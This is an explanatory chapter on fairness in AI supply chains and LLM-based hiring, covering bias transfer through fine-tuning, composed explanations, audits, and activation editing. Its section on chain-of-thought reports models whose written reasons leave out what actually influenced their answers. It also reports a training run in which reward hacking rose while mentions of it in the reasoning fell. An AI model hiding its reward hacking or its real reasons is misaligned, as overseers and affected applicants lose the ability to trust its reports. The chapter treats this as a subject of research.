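About a third of the people in Adult Income are women, so in a test of 488 people, changing the predictions for four women would move the gap by about 0.025, which is most of the increase in System 1. The pattern across all the systems is more informative. Discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% on one dataset and 8% on the other, but on some measures it occasionally multiplied a gap by as much as ten. Some of those multiples probably come from gaps that started close to zero. Madigan and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, which seems right even if one discounts the largest increases.

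*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives an example in the other direction. Two language models negotiated over how to divide intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight invented patients. One model could draw on documents about an ethical theory, and in some runs the other was told to favour certain demographic groups. Neither model's own allocation was adequate, but the one they negotiated could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone.

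### What survives fine-tuning

In the hiring example, an auditor can at least run each tool separately. A fine-tuned model can't be split this way, because fine-tuning changes the original model's parameters. A developer who starts from someone else's model therefore wants to know whether its biases will remain after fine-tuning, and whether the supplier's efforts to remove them will still work.

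A linear model shows how a bias can persist. Each step of training on a new case $x$ with outcome $y$ changes the weights by an amount proportional to

$$\big(y - \sigma(w \cdot x)\big)\,x,$$

where $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the current prediction. If some input is zero in every new case, its weight never moves. Say the original lender's model takes points off for one postcode, and a second lender fine-tunes it on its own borrowers, none of whom live there. The deduction survives untouched. No test on the second lender's data can detect it, and it takes effect on the day someone from that postcode applies.

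Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found the same thing in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a large training set, then fine-tuned the resulting model on other tasks whose images had no squares. Pasting a square onto a test image still caused mistakes. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only its last layer, which is common and takes less compute. They then tried to cancel the bias by scattering squares at random across the new training images. This worked only when they retrained the whole network.

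They also tested a more realistic bias by training a model to tell old faces from young ones on photographs that over-represented old men and young women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, with equal numbers of old and young. The new model still tended to call men old. When they retrained only the last layer, this tendency remained even if the new data also included equal numbers of old and young men. So a model can keep a bias from its original training data even after a developer fine-tunes it on a balanced dataset.

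In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a language model's tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she" made almost no difference after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model, RoBERTa, to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The final occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Scrambling the model's word representations before fine-tuning, or starting from a model with no earlier training, left the pattern across occupations much the same.

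The fine-tuning data did predict the final bias. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the upstream bias by about as much as the mitigation did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Fixing the developer's own data may not be enough to remove bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the bias hardly changed. In the toxicity task, removing every comment that mentioned a group such as gay people helped only if the model had no earlier training. The pre-trained model rated the single word "gay" as toxic, apparently because of how people use it on the web.

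I think the two studies fit together reasonably well.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on a large dataset with strong biases of its own, which mostly overrode the upstream ones. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the new data contained little or nothing that could correct the upstream bias. An upstream bias is therefore most likely to survive when the new dataset is small or lacks examples that could correct it, and when the developer retrains only part of the model.

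Mitigating bias upstream can sometimes help. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reduced bias by fine-tuning the upstream model to mitigate it before adapting the model to other tasks. Steed and colleagues accept that such a step can help. But Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises average error, often amplifies the biases in the new data. They propose training against the worst case instead.

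Many developers now adapt a language model by putting instructions and examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the results of Steed and others don't apply to models adapted this way. They asked four models, from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, which of two workers a "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to. Across 40 occupations, each model's gender bias before prompting correlated with its bias after prompting at 0.94 or higher, and no debiasing prompt worked consistently. They measured bias the same way before and after, whereas many earlier studies had used two different measures, which can hide a connection.

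But a high correlation means only that the pattern across occupations persisted, and the size of the bias can still change. For the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers gave it plain instructions. A supplier's bias results are therefore a fair guide to which occupations a prompted model will get wrong, but they predict poorly how often it will do so.

### AI supply chains as graphs

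*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supply chain as the network of organisations whose models and datasets together make up one product. It represents the chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a model or dataset and an arrow runs from each component to anything built from it. In one example, one tool turns scanned pages into text, a second extracts facts from that text, and a model uses those facts to rate candidates for the hiring tool that an employer buys.

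The graph makes several problems easier to state. A company usually knows its direct suppliers but not theirs. If a base model and a fine-tuning dataset both draw on the same collection of résumés, the final model may be overconfident about people like those in it, and its developer won't know to check. When a supplier updates its model, the change can break products further down the chain, and the developers of those products may be unable to reverse the effect. The graph can also contain loops, for example when a language model writes articles that its developer later collects as training data.

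Hopkins and colleagues then studied two consequences in detail, one for explanations and one for fairness.

### Explanations that pass through several companies

An employer may have to explain why it rejected an applicant when the decision depends on models it doesn't own. LIME needs hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, and sending them all through other companies' services could multiply the cost. Hopkins and colleagues therefore assume that each supplier explains its own model and the next company in the chain combines the explanations.

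One approach combines local linear explanations, such as LIME's, using the chain rule from calculus. Suppose an extraction tool's experience rating rises by 0.5 for each extra year of work, and the hiring score rises by 4 for each point of that rating. The hiring score then rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 for each extra year. With several inputs and outputs, the same method multiplies matrices instead of single numbers.

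Errors also multiply across stages. If the explanation at each stage shows only 80% of the true effect, the combined explanation shows 64% after two stages and 51% after three. The applicant would then think a year of experience counts for about half as much as it does. For the combined explanation to show 80% after three stages, each company would have to report about 93% of the effect at its own stage.

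Errors that are right on average don't solve the problem. Let each stage report either 80% or 120% of the true effect, with equal chances. The combined figure is still correct on average, but the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{1.04^{\,d} - 1}$$

after $d$ stages, which is 20% for one stage, 35% for three and 69% for ten.

The theorem that Hopkins and colleagues prove is a general version of this second case. Number the models in a single chain from 1, the one the employer uses, to $d$, the furthest upstream, and let $e_j$ be the expected squared error of the explanation at model $j$. Then

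$$e_1 \le C^{\,d-1} e_d + K \sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C^{\,\tau-1}.$$

The constant $C$ is larger when the models' outputs are more sensitive to their inputs and when their explanations are noisier, and $K$ also depends on the noise. If $C$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and some chains reach it. The bound levels off if $C$ is below 1, but the models then damp the true effects too, so an error of fixed size matters more.

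The proof makes the strong assumptions that each stage's errors are random, average zero and are independent of everything upstream, and that every model is smooth near the case in question. A supplier that consistently understates the importance of one input, as in the 80% example, violates the assumption of random errors. A model built from decision trees violates the smoothness assumption, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

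Hopkins and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each model could have several suppliers. They generated artificial people with 12 features, trained small neural networks on them and linked the networks into trees of varying depth and width. In each of 50 trials, they compared the explanation assembled from the separate parts with the one LIME produced from the whole system for 100 inputs. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the trees got deeper or wider.

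They also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change before the decision changed. The assembled explanation consistently required more. Someone seeking recourse would therefore get worse guidance and have to do more to be approved, even if every company in the chain had explained its own model in good faith.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The researchers say that the training conditions weren't realistic, and that randomly initialised networks would have worked as well because only the explanations mattered. LIME used 50 or 100 samples per explanation, fewer than it typically needs, so a careful supplier would probably introduce less error. The end-to-end explanation was also a LIME estimate, so some of the disagreement must be noise in the benchmark. Real suppliers often give no explanation of their model, which leaves nothing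 to combine.

If the employer can query the whole chain, it can also get around the problem. At one cent per query, a thousand queries would cost $10 per applicant, which is a lot to spend on everyone who applies but not on the few who ask for an explanation.

### A fairness constraint set upstream

The second study asks what happens when a supplier makes its base model fair by some measure and a customer then fine-tunes it. Hopkins and colleagues treat the base model as a weighted sum of features it has learned,

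$$f_p(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

and fine-tuning as choosing new weights $r_i$ for the same features.

A customer who fine-tunes a model can undo its fairness constraint, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose two learned features are each 0.3 higher on average in group A than in group B. The supplier gives them weights of 1 and −1, so the differences cancel and both groups get the same average score. The customer finds that weights of 1 and 1 suit its task better, and the gap becomes 0.6. The supplier's model card could still truthfully report a gap of zero for the original model.

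But the constraint leaves a mark even when the customer undoes it, because it influenced which features the base model learned. The second theorem puts this as

$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5 \;\le\; \lVert r \rVert \;\le\; \eta_v\,C_6.$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_v$ limit how far the base model and the customer's model depend on the attribute the supplier protected, and $\eta_v$ limits how far the customer's model depends on another attribute the customer wants to protect. Loosening the supplier's constraint raises the minimum size of the weights, while the customer's own constraint caps their size, so the customer may be unable to loosen the first and meet the second. $C_5$ and $C_6$ change with the direction of the weights, so the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy a customer would lose in practice.

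To measure that, the researchers trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, and the background played the part of the protected attribute. Each model minimised

$$\text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{fairness gap},$$

first as a base model and then in fine-tuning. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 25.6 at both stages and used three measures of fairness: demographic parity, equal false positive rates and equalised odds.

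Stronger fairness constraints on the base model left the customer with worse trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The best fine-tuned model was less accurate for a given fairness gap and had a larger gap for a given accuracy. The supplier's choice of fairness measure affected the available trade-offs more than the customer's did, and there was no consistent benefit when both chose the same measure.

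Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. Fine-tuning changed only the last layer, the setting where Salman and colleagues found upstream biases hardest to remove. The network could learn new features if a customer retrained all of it. The base and fine-tuning data came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test what happens when a customer has a different population. A bird's background is also a much simpler attribute than race or sex, and there is no dispute about how to record it.

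Hopkins and colleagues warn against treating the result as an argument against upstream fairness constraints, since a supplier that imposes none also makes a choice that affects its customers. In practice, a supplier should say which constraint it imposed and how strongly. It could also offer an unconstrained version so that customers can compare the two on their own task.

### Who answers for the result

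These findings make it harder to assign blame. Take a hiring process with three tools from three suppliers, each of which sees only the people who got through the previous stage:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Résumé reader passes | 8,000 (80%) | 7,200 (72%) | 0.90 |
| Rating model passes | 4,000 (50%) | 3,240 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Interview model passes | 1,000 (25%) | 729 (22.5%) | 0.90 |
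| Whole process | 10% | 7.3% | 0.73 |

Every supplier can say that its tool meets the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it. Any one supplier could bring the overall ratio up to 0.80 by raising its own tool's ratio to 0.99, but none has an obvious duty to do so.

Philosophers of technology call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning. In 2023, Cobbe, Veale and Singh applied the idea to supply chains, as did Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which summarises this work, responsibility spreads along the chain, and people tend to accept it only for the components they directly control.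 This attitude is natural for an engineer who builds one module, but in the table's example it would leave nobody responsible for the 0.73.

*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists such gaps between organisations among the conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. That seems too strong for the hiring case, because the employer chose all three tools, can count who gets through, and can stop using any of them. The claim fits better when the last company in the chain can neither test nor replace the components.

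*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the harm, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent it, without releasing the user from responsibility. In the table, the three suppliers contributed equally, so the division depends on the other criteria. Only the employer can see the whole process, so the employer should have to test it. Each supplier controls its own model, so it should have to help once the employer shows it a problem. Under this proposal, a court would still have a lot of discretion, and a rejected applicant would still have several companies to pursue.

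### Contracts, disclosure and tests of the whole system

The same paper gives three reasons why the company that uses the system may never learn of a risk, and each calls for a different remedy. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential. It may not know that it has created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components interact.

Contracts and disclosure duties can deal with confidentiality. An employer could require each supplier to provide error rates by group, describe any fairness constraint it imposed, and name the models and datasets it built on, which would help reveal shared training data. These duties have to apply to every supplier in the chain, because a supplier can't disclose what its own suppliers never told it, and fine-tuned models are often less thoroughly documented than their parent models. The contract should also require the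 supplier to give notice before an update and keep the old version available long enough for the employer to test the new one.

The employer needs permission to test the supplier's model for risks that the supplier doesn't know about. This includes the right to run altered job applications through the model and to publish the results, or at least report them to a regulator.

Only a test of the whole system can find a risk that comes from interaction between its components. The employer submits complete applications and compares the final decisions by group. If it also records each tool's output, it can see where applicants dropped out, as in the table. It can then replace one component and run the test again. For example, if typed résumés let every applicant through the first stage and the later pass rates stayed the same, the overall ratio would rise from 0.73 to 0.81.

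That kind of substitution doesn't work inside a fine-tuned model. Hopkins and colleagues compare conventional components to Lego bricks and AI components to a blended soup, because one can't remove the base model after fine-tuning. The nearest equivalent is to fine-tune a different base model on the same data and compare the results, which costs more and requires a second supplier.

FAccT's 2026 programme included a tutorial on these problems. Its organisers acknowledged that the field's tools for auditing individual algorithms often work poorly on systems built from many companies' parts. Much of the difficulty is about bargaining power, though some is technical. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examine who in a supply chain can stop, correct, compensate for or prevent a harm in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, and argue that this depends on the structure of the market.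 A few well-resourced companies dominate the most advanced models, and a product built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. A large hospital group may be able to insist on test results and notice of updates, while a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms.

Legal duties on suppliers would help the clinic more than advice on contracts. They would need to require suppliers to disclose at least the facts a customer can't discover, such as the training data, the version history and the constraints imposed upstream. The customer would still have to test the combined system on its own patients, because no supplier has seen that system.

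## General-purpose language models used for decisions

Instead of buying a specialized hiring tool, an employer can now give a general-purpose language model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. An insurer can ask the same model whether a claim looks genuine. The developer trained the model on a very large amount of text for no particular task, so the model has no original setting. The employer's prompt supplies much of what a fairness test needs, such as the meaning of "qualified", and the employer can rewrite it in a minute.

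### Whether anyone can certify a general model as fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can certify a large language model (LLM) as fair apart from its uses. A lender can delete the column for sex from its records, but protected attributes can't be withheld from an LLM in the same way, because ordinary text is full of information about sex, age and origin, and removing it distorts the meaning. In the paper's example, Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can't guess that she went to Brazil.

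Group measures are hard to apply for a different reason: an auditor can calculate error rates only for a particular population, and a huge collection of text is not a sample of any population. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might meet. Fairness requirements can also conflict between uses. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor asking about a drug needs an answer that takes pregnancy into account. If the developer could remove everything the model had learned about sex, that would help the lender but might harm the doctor's patients.

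Testing every use separately is hardly practical. A developer who wanted to check 20 uses in 10 countries for 8 protected attributes would need 1,600 tests, or 7,200 if the tests also covered every pair of attributes, such as race and sex together. Testing for individual fairness would also require a measure of similarity for each use, and testing for counterfactual fairness would require a causal model for each.

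This is a good argument against a general certificate, though "impossibility" overstates it. Anthis and colleagues reason informally and allow that someone may invent a definition that avoids these problems. The argument doesn't rule out certifying a single use. Once an employer has fixed the model version, the prompt and the applicants, an auditor can compare selection rates as she would for any other hiring tool, and Anthis and colleagues recommend this kind of specific test. They also suggest that models may eventually follow a general command to apply the right standard of fairness in each context.

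Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, agree that fairness depends on context but still recommend steps for two kinds of company: providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it themselves. Providers should correct flagrant problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They should also study how their training choices affect later uses, report general correlations between the model's behaviour and the groups people belong to, and disclose which companies they supply. Deployers should disclose what they use the model for and whether they have modified it. They should also test it before and after launch, on real and artificial cases, with outsiders doing some of the testing.

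Raman and colleagues are wary of rules requiring providers to remove bias from a general model, because a model that can't produce racist language may be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. They also accept that information doesn't guarantee accountability. Their division of labour relies on employers to run the tests. This is sensible because only the employer knows its own prompt and applicants, but few employers in New York published an audit even after a law required some of them to.

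### What realistic detail did to anti-bias instructions

The easiest way for an employer to limit bias is to tell the model not to discriminate, and earlier studies had found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in more realistic prompts. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

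To make the prompts more realistic, they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was:

| Prompt | Form of answer | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
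| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | Not measurable |
| With details about Meta and the 10% limit | Reasoning, then yes or no | Gap returns |

Among the open models, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap remained about as large when they deleted that language.

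Whether an 11-point gap in selection rates fails the four-fifths rule depends on the share of people the model selects. Rates of 81% and 70% give an impact ratio of 0.86 and pass, while rates of 31% and 20% give 0.65 and fail. A gap of a few points therefore matters most for an employer that interviews a small share of its applicants.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

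These are still simulations, mostly without detailed job descriptions. But they are strong evidence that a fairness test on a simple prompt can't be relied on for a longer prompt, even with the same model, résumés and anti-bias instruction.

### Audits of newer models

Results also change with the version of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of invented applicants to each of fourteen models and asked whether to call each one back. The two applicants in a pair differed only in having a name typical of Black or of white Americans. A positive gap means that the model favoured white names:

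| Model | Released | Gap in callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names or men. Gao and colleagues think developers' later rounds of training first reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and used a single short prompt throughout. Given what Karvonen and Marks found, the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold with a longer prompt.

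A model can also make different decisions for many pairs of applicants even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some of the 15% may have nothing to do with race, since two typically white names might also get different answers. Comparing such names would show how much of the 15% comes from sensitivity to names in general.

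The choice of output also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human-resources expert. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's gap in the recruiter role was $899.

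Part of that gap came from the résumés' wording. The men's résumés used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic", reflecting how people often describe them. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives and phrases, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as the recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as the expert. Whether an audit finds bias can therefore depend on a few words describing the model's role.

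Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias by name in four models, including for surnames associated with Indian castes. They asked the models for judgements in six formats on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. When a model compared two applicants, the order in which it received them significantly affected which one it chose. This could accidentally create a gap between ethnic groups, because some groups have more surnames late in the alphabet than others. If an employer sends applicants in alphabetical order and the model tends to prefer the first, people with those surnames will be chosen less often.

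The four audits disagree partly because they measured different things. An employer needs to test its own prompt, output format and model version, and test again when any of them changes, rather than rely on the audit with the most models or résumés.

### Finding the words that affected a decision

An audit may show that a model favours one group without showing why it rejected a particular applicant. One approach is to score how much each word of the résumé contributed to the decision, using the same attribution methods that researchers use for other models. For their 2026 FAccT tutorial, Jourdan and Poché used Interpreto, an open-source library that applies these methods to both classification and generated text.

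Redundant clues are a particular problem in résumés. Suppose a model raises its salary estimate by $900 if a résumé contains any of "Mr.", a male first name or "he/him". When all three are present, deleting one changes nothing, and Shapley values assign each only $300. The full $900 appears only when all three are changed together, which is how Keita and colleagues tested names, titles and pronouns.

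Attribution is harder when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The words that most affect the final "no" may then be in the model's own text, such as "limited leadership experience", and the auditor still has to find out what in the résumé led to that phrase. Word scores are therefore most useful for choosing which parts of a résumé to change and test. Attribution methods also disagree with each other on text, which is another reason to run that test before giving an applicant the scores as her explanation.

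### The model's own stated reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation. Developers often have it write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. These steps read much like a recruiter's notes and take very little effort to produce, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers. In one early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and gave other reasons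 for the wrong answers.

Newer models, trained to reason at length before they answer, were only somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In the hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons in the conditions where interview rates differed by race or gender, and had GPT-4o check them as well. They found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either one. Yet asking for reasoning had removed the racial gap in one of the earlier prompts. Writing out the reasoning can evidently affect a decision without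 disclosing everything that influenced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends stated reasons against tests of this type. It argues that an explanation compresses the reasoning behind an answer, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. This is a fair point about a maths problem, but if a rejected applicant's race affected the decision, an explanation that lists only her experience and skills will lead her to think that race played no part.

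Tests with planted hints also detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests a model's explanations of its answers to ordinary prompts, by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. In one example, a model asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 always included *Phineas and Ferb*. The model's stated reason was the show's popularity, but the experiments suggested a cause that its reasoning left out. An employer could test a résumé rejection the same way, by removing the weakness the model gave as its reason and checking whether the model still rejects the applicant.

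Training a model to give more acceptable reasons could make those reasons less informative. Google introduced its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model's safety card, as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking, or getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

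The run did not involve hiring, but if a vendor penalised a model for mentioning race in its reasons, the model might likewise stop mentioning race while still using it in its decisions.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on a model's stated reasons. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that 21.7% depended on the written steps reflecting the model's real reasoning. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35. Barez and colleagues still consider such text useful for communication and monitoring. If the text shows a model planning to reject women, that is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

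### Editing what the model represents

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to change how it handles race or gender directly. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ associated with race. They then changed each list $v$ to

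$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average 3 and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. Lists at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in every layer.

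The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases, including for résumés that revealed race only through a college. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

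This partly answers Anthis and colleagues' worry that correcting a model for one use will damage it for another. The edit runs only while the model processes a prompt, so a company could switch it on for hiring and leave it off for medical questions. But an employer that rents a model through an online interface can't edit its activations, so the provider would have to offer the edit. Karvonen and Marks also had no records of job performance, so they couldn't test whether the edited models picked the right people.

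### When a finding about internals holds elsewhere

An employer that adopts such an edit needs to know whether it will work on its own prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of claim that researchers often confuse. Applied to race in hiring, they are:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains uncertain |
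|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about race | A classifier can predict race from them | Whether the model uses the information |
| Editing the activations changes interview rates | Results with and without the edit | Whether the effect holds on other prompts |
| This applicant would have got an interview if the model had represented her race differently | An edit that changes her decision and alters only race | Whether the edit altered anything else |

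Confusing the first two has practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a classifier accurately predicted a concept from a model's activations, but pushing the activations in the direction the classifier used didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In other cases, removing part of a network suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the result didn't hold on different data.

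A rejected applicant cares about the third claim, which is the hardest to establish. The employer could run her résumé again with the edit and find that the answer changes to yes. But names also convey education and income, so a direction based on them may combine race with class. If race and class always vary together in the data, researchers can't separate them without additional examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.

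Karvonen and Marks' edit carried over to new prompts better than one might have expected. They found the directions using short artificial scenarios written by a language model, then applied them to real résumés in prompts that included details about different companies and the 10% limit. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), on two smaller models, roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. Karvonen and Marks' result is encouraging, but it comes from a few open models and résumés from a single occupational category.

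Directions are harder to reuse in another model because the same direction has no fixed meaning in a different network, so Karvonen and Marks calculated new ones for each model. Their method didn't transfer completely either. Setting the activations along the direction to zero, instead of to the midpoint, worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. After a model is updated or fine-tuned, an employer should therefore have the provider recalculate the directions and should repeat the hiring tests.

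### When many employers use the same model

A good test of one employer's system can miss the harm from many employers using the same model. Suppose the same 10,000 qualified applicants apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, all three reject about 80 of the applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If the employers use the same model with the same prompt, all three reject the same 2,000. An auditor who tests each employer's system separately finds a 20% error rate in both cases.

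In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan described this situation as "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse choices overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's judgement. Raman and colleagues cite work by Bommasani and others (2022) on the resulting uniformity and warn that the same mistake could follow a person across employment, education and housing.

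Checking each employer separately for group differences can miss a difference in who gets rejected by all of them. Three employers could each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people in both groups, but reject the same people in group A and make independent mistakes in group B. Qualified people in group A would then be 25 times as likely to be rejected by all three (20% compared with 0.8%).

How often this happens with language models is unclear. Different prompts and answer formats probably reduce the overlap somewhat, since they change decisions even within one model. Using different providers may help less than hoped. Gao and colleagues tested models from eight providers, and the newer ones all either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. But models with the same direction of bias don't necessarily reject the same individuals. Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models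 the same invented applicants, so their data could show how many applicants every model rejected, but they reported only each model's separate results.

Vendors could increase the overlap further. According to Gao and colleagues, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses screening software from Workday. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers.

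To measure the overlap, a regulator would first need to know which employers use the same model, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose their customers. It would then need to follow the same applicants, real or invented, through many employers' systems, and compare the share of qualified people whom every employer rejects with the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example above, the first figure is 25 times the second because the employers share a model. Human recruiters also agree with each other to some extent, so the regulator should measure their overlap before attributing all of the excess to the model.
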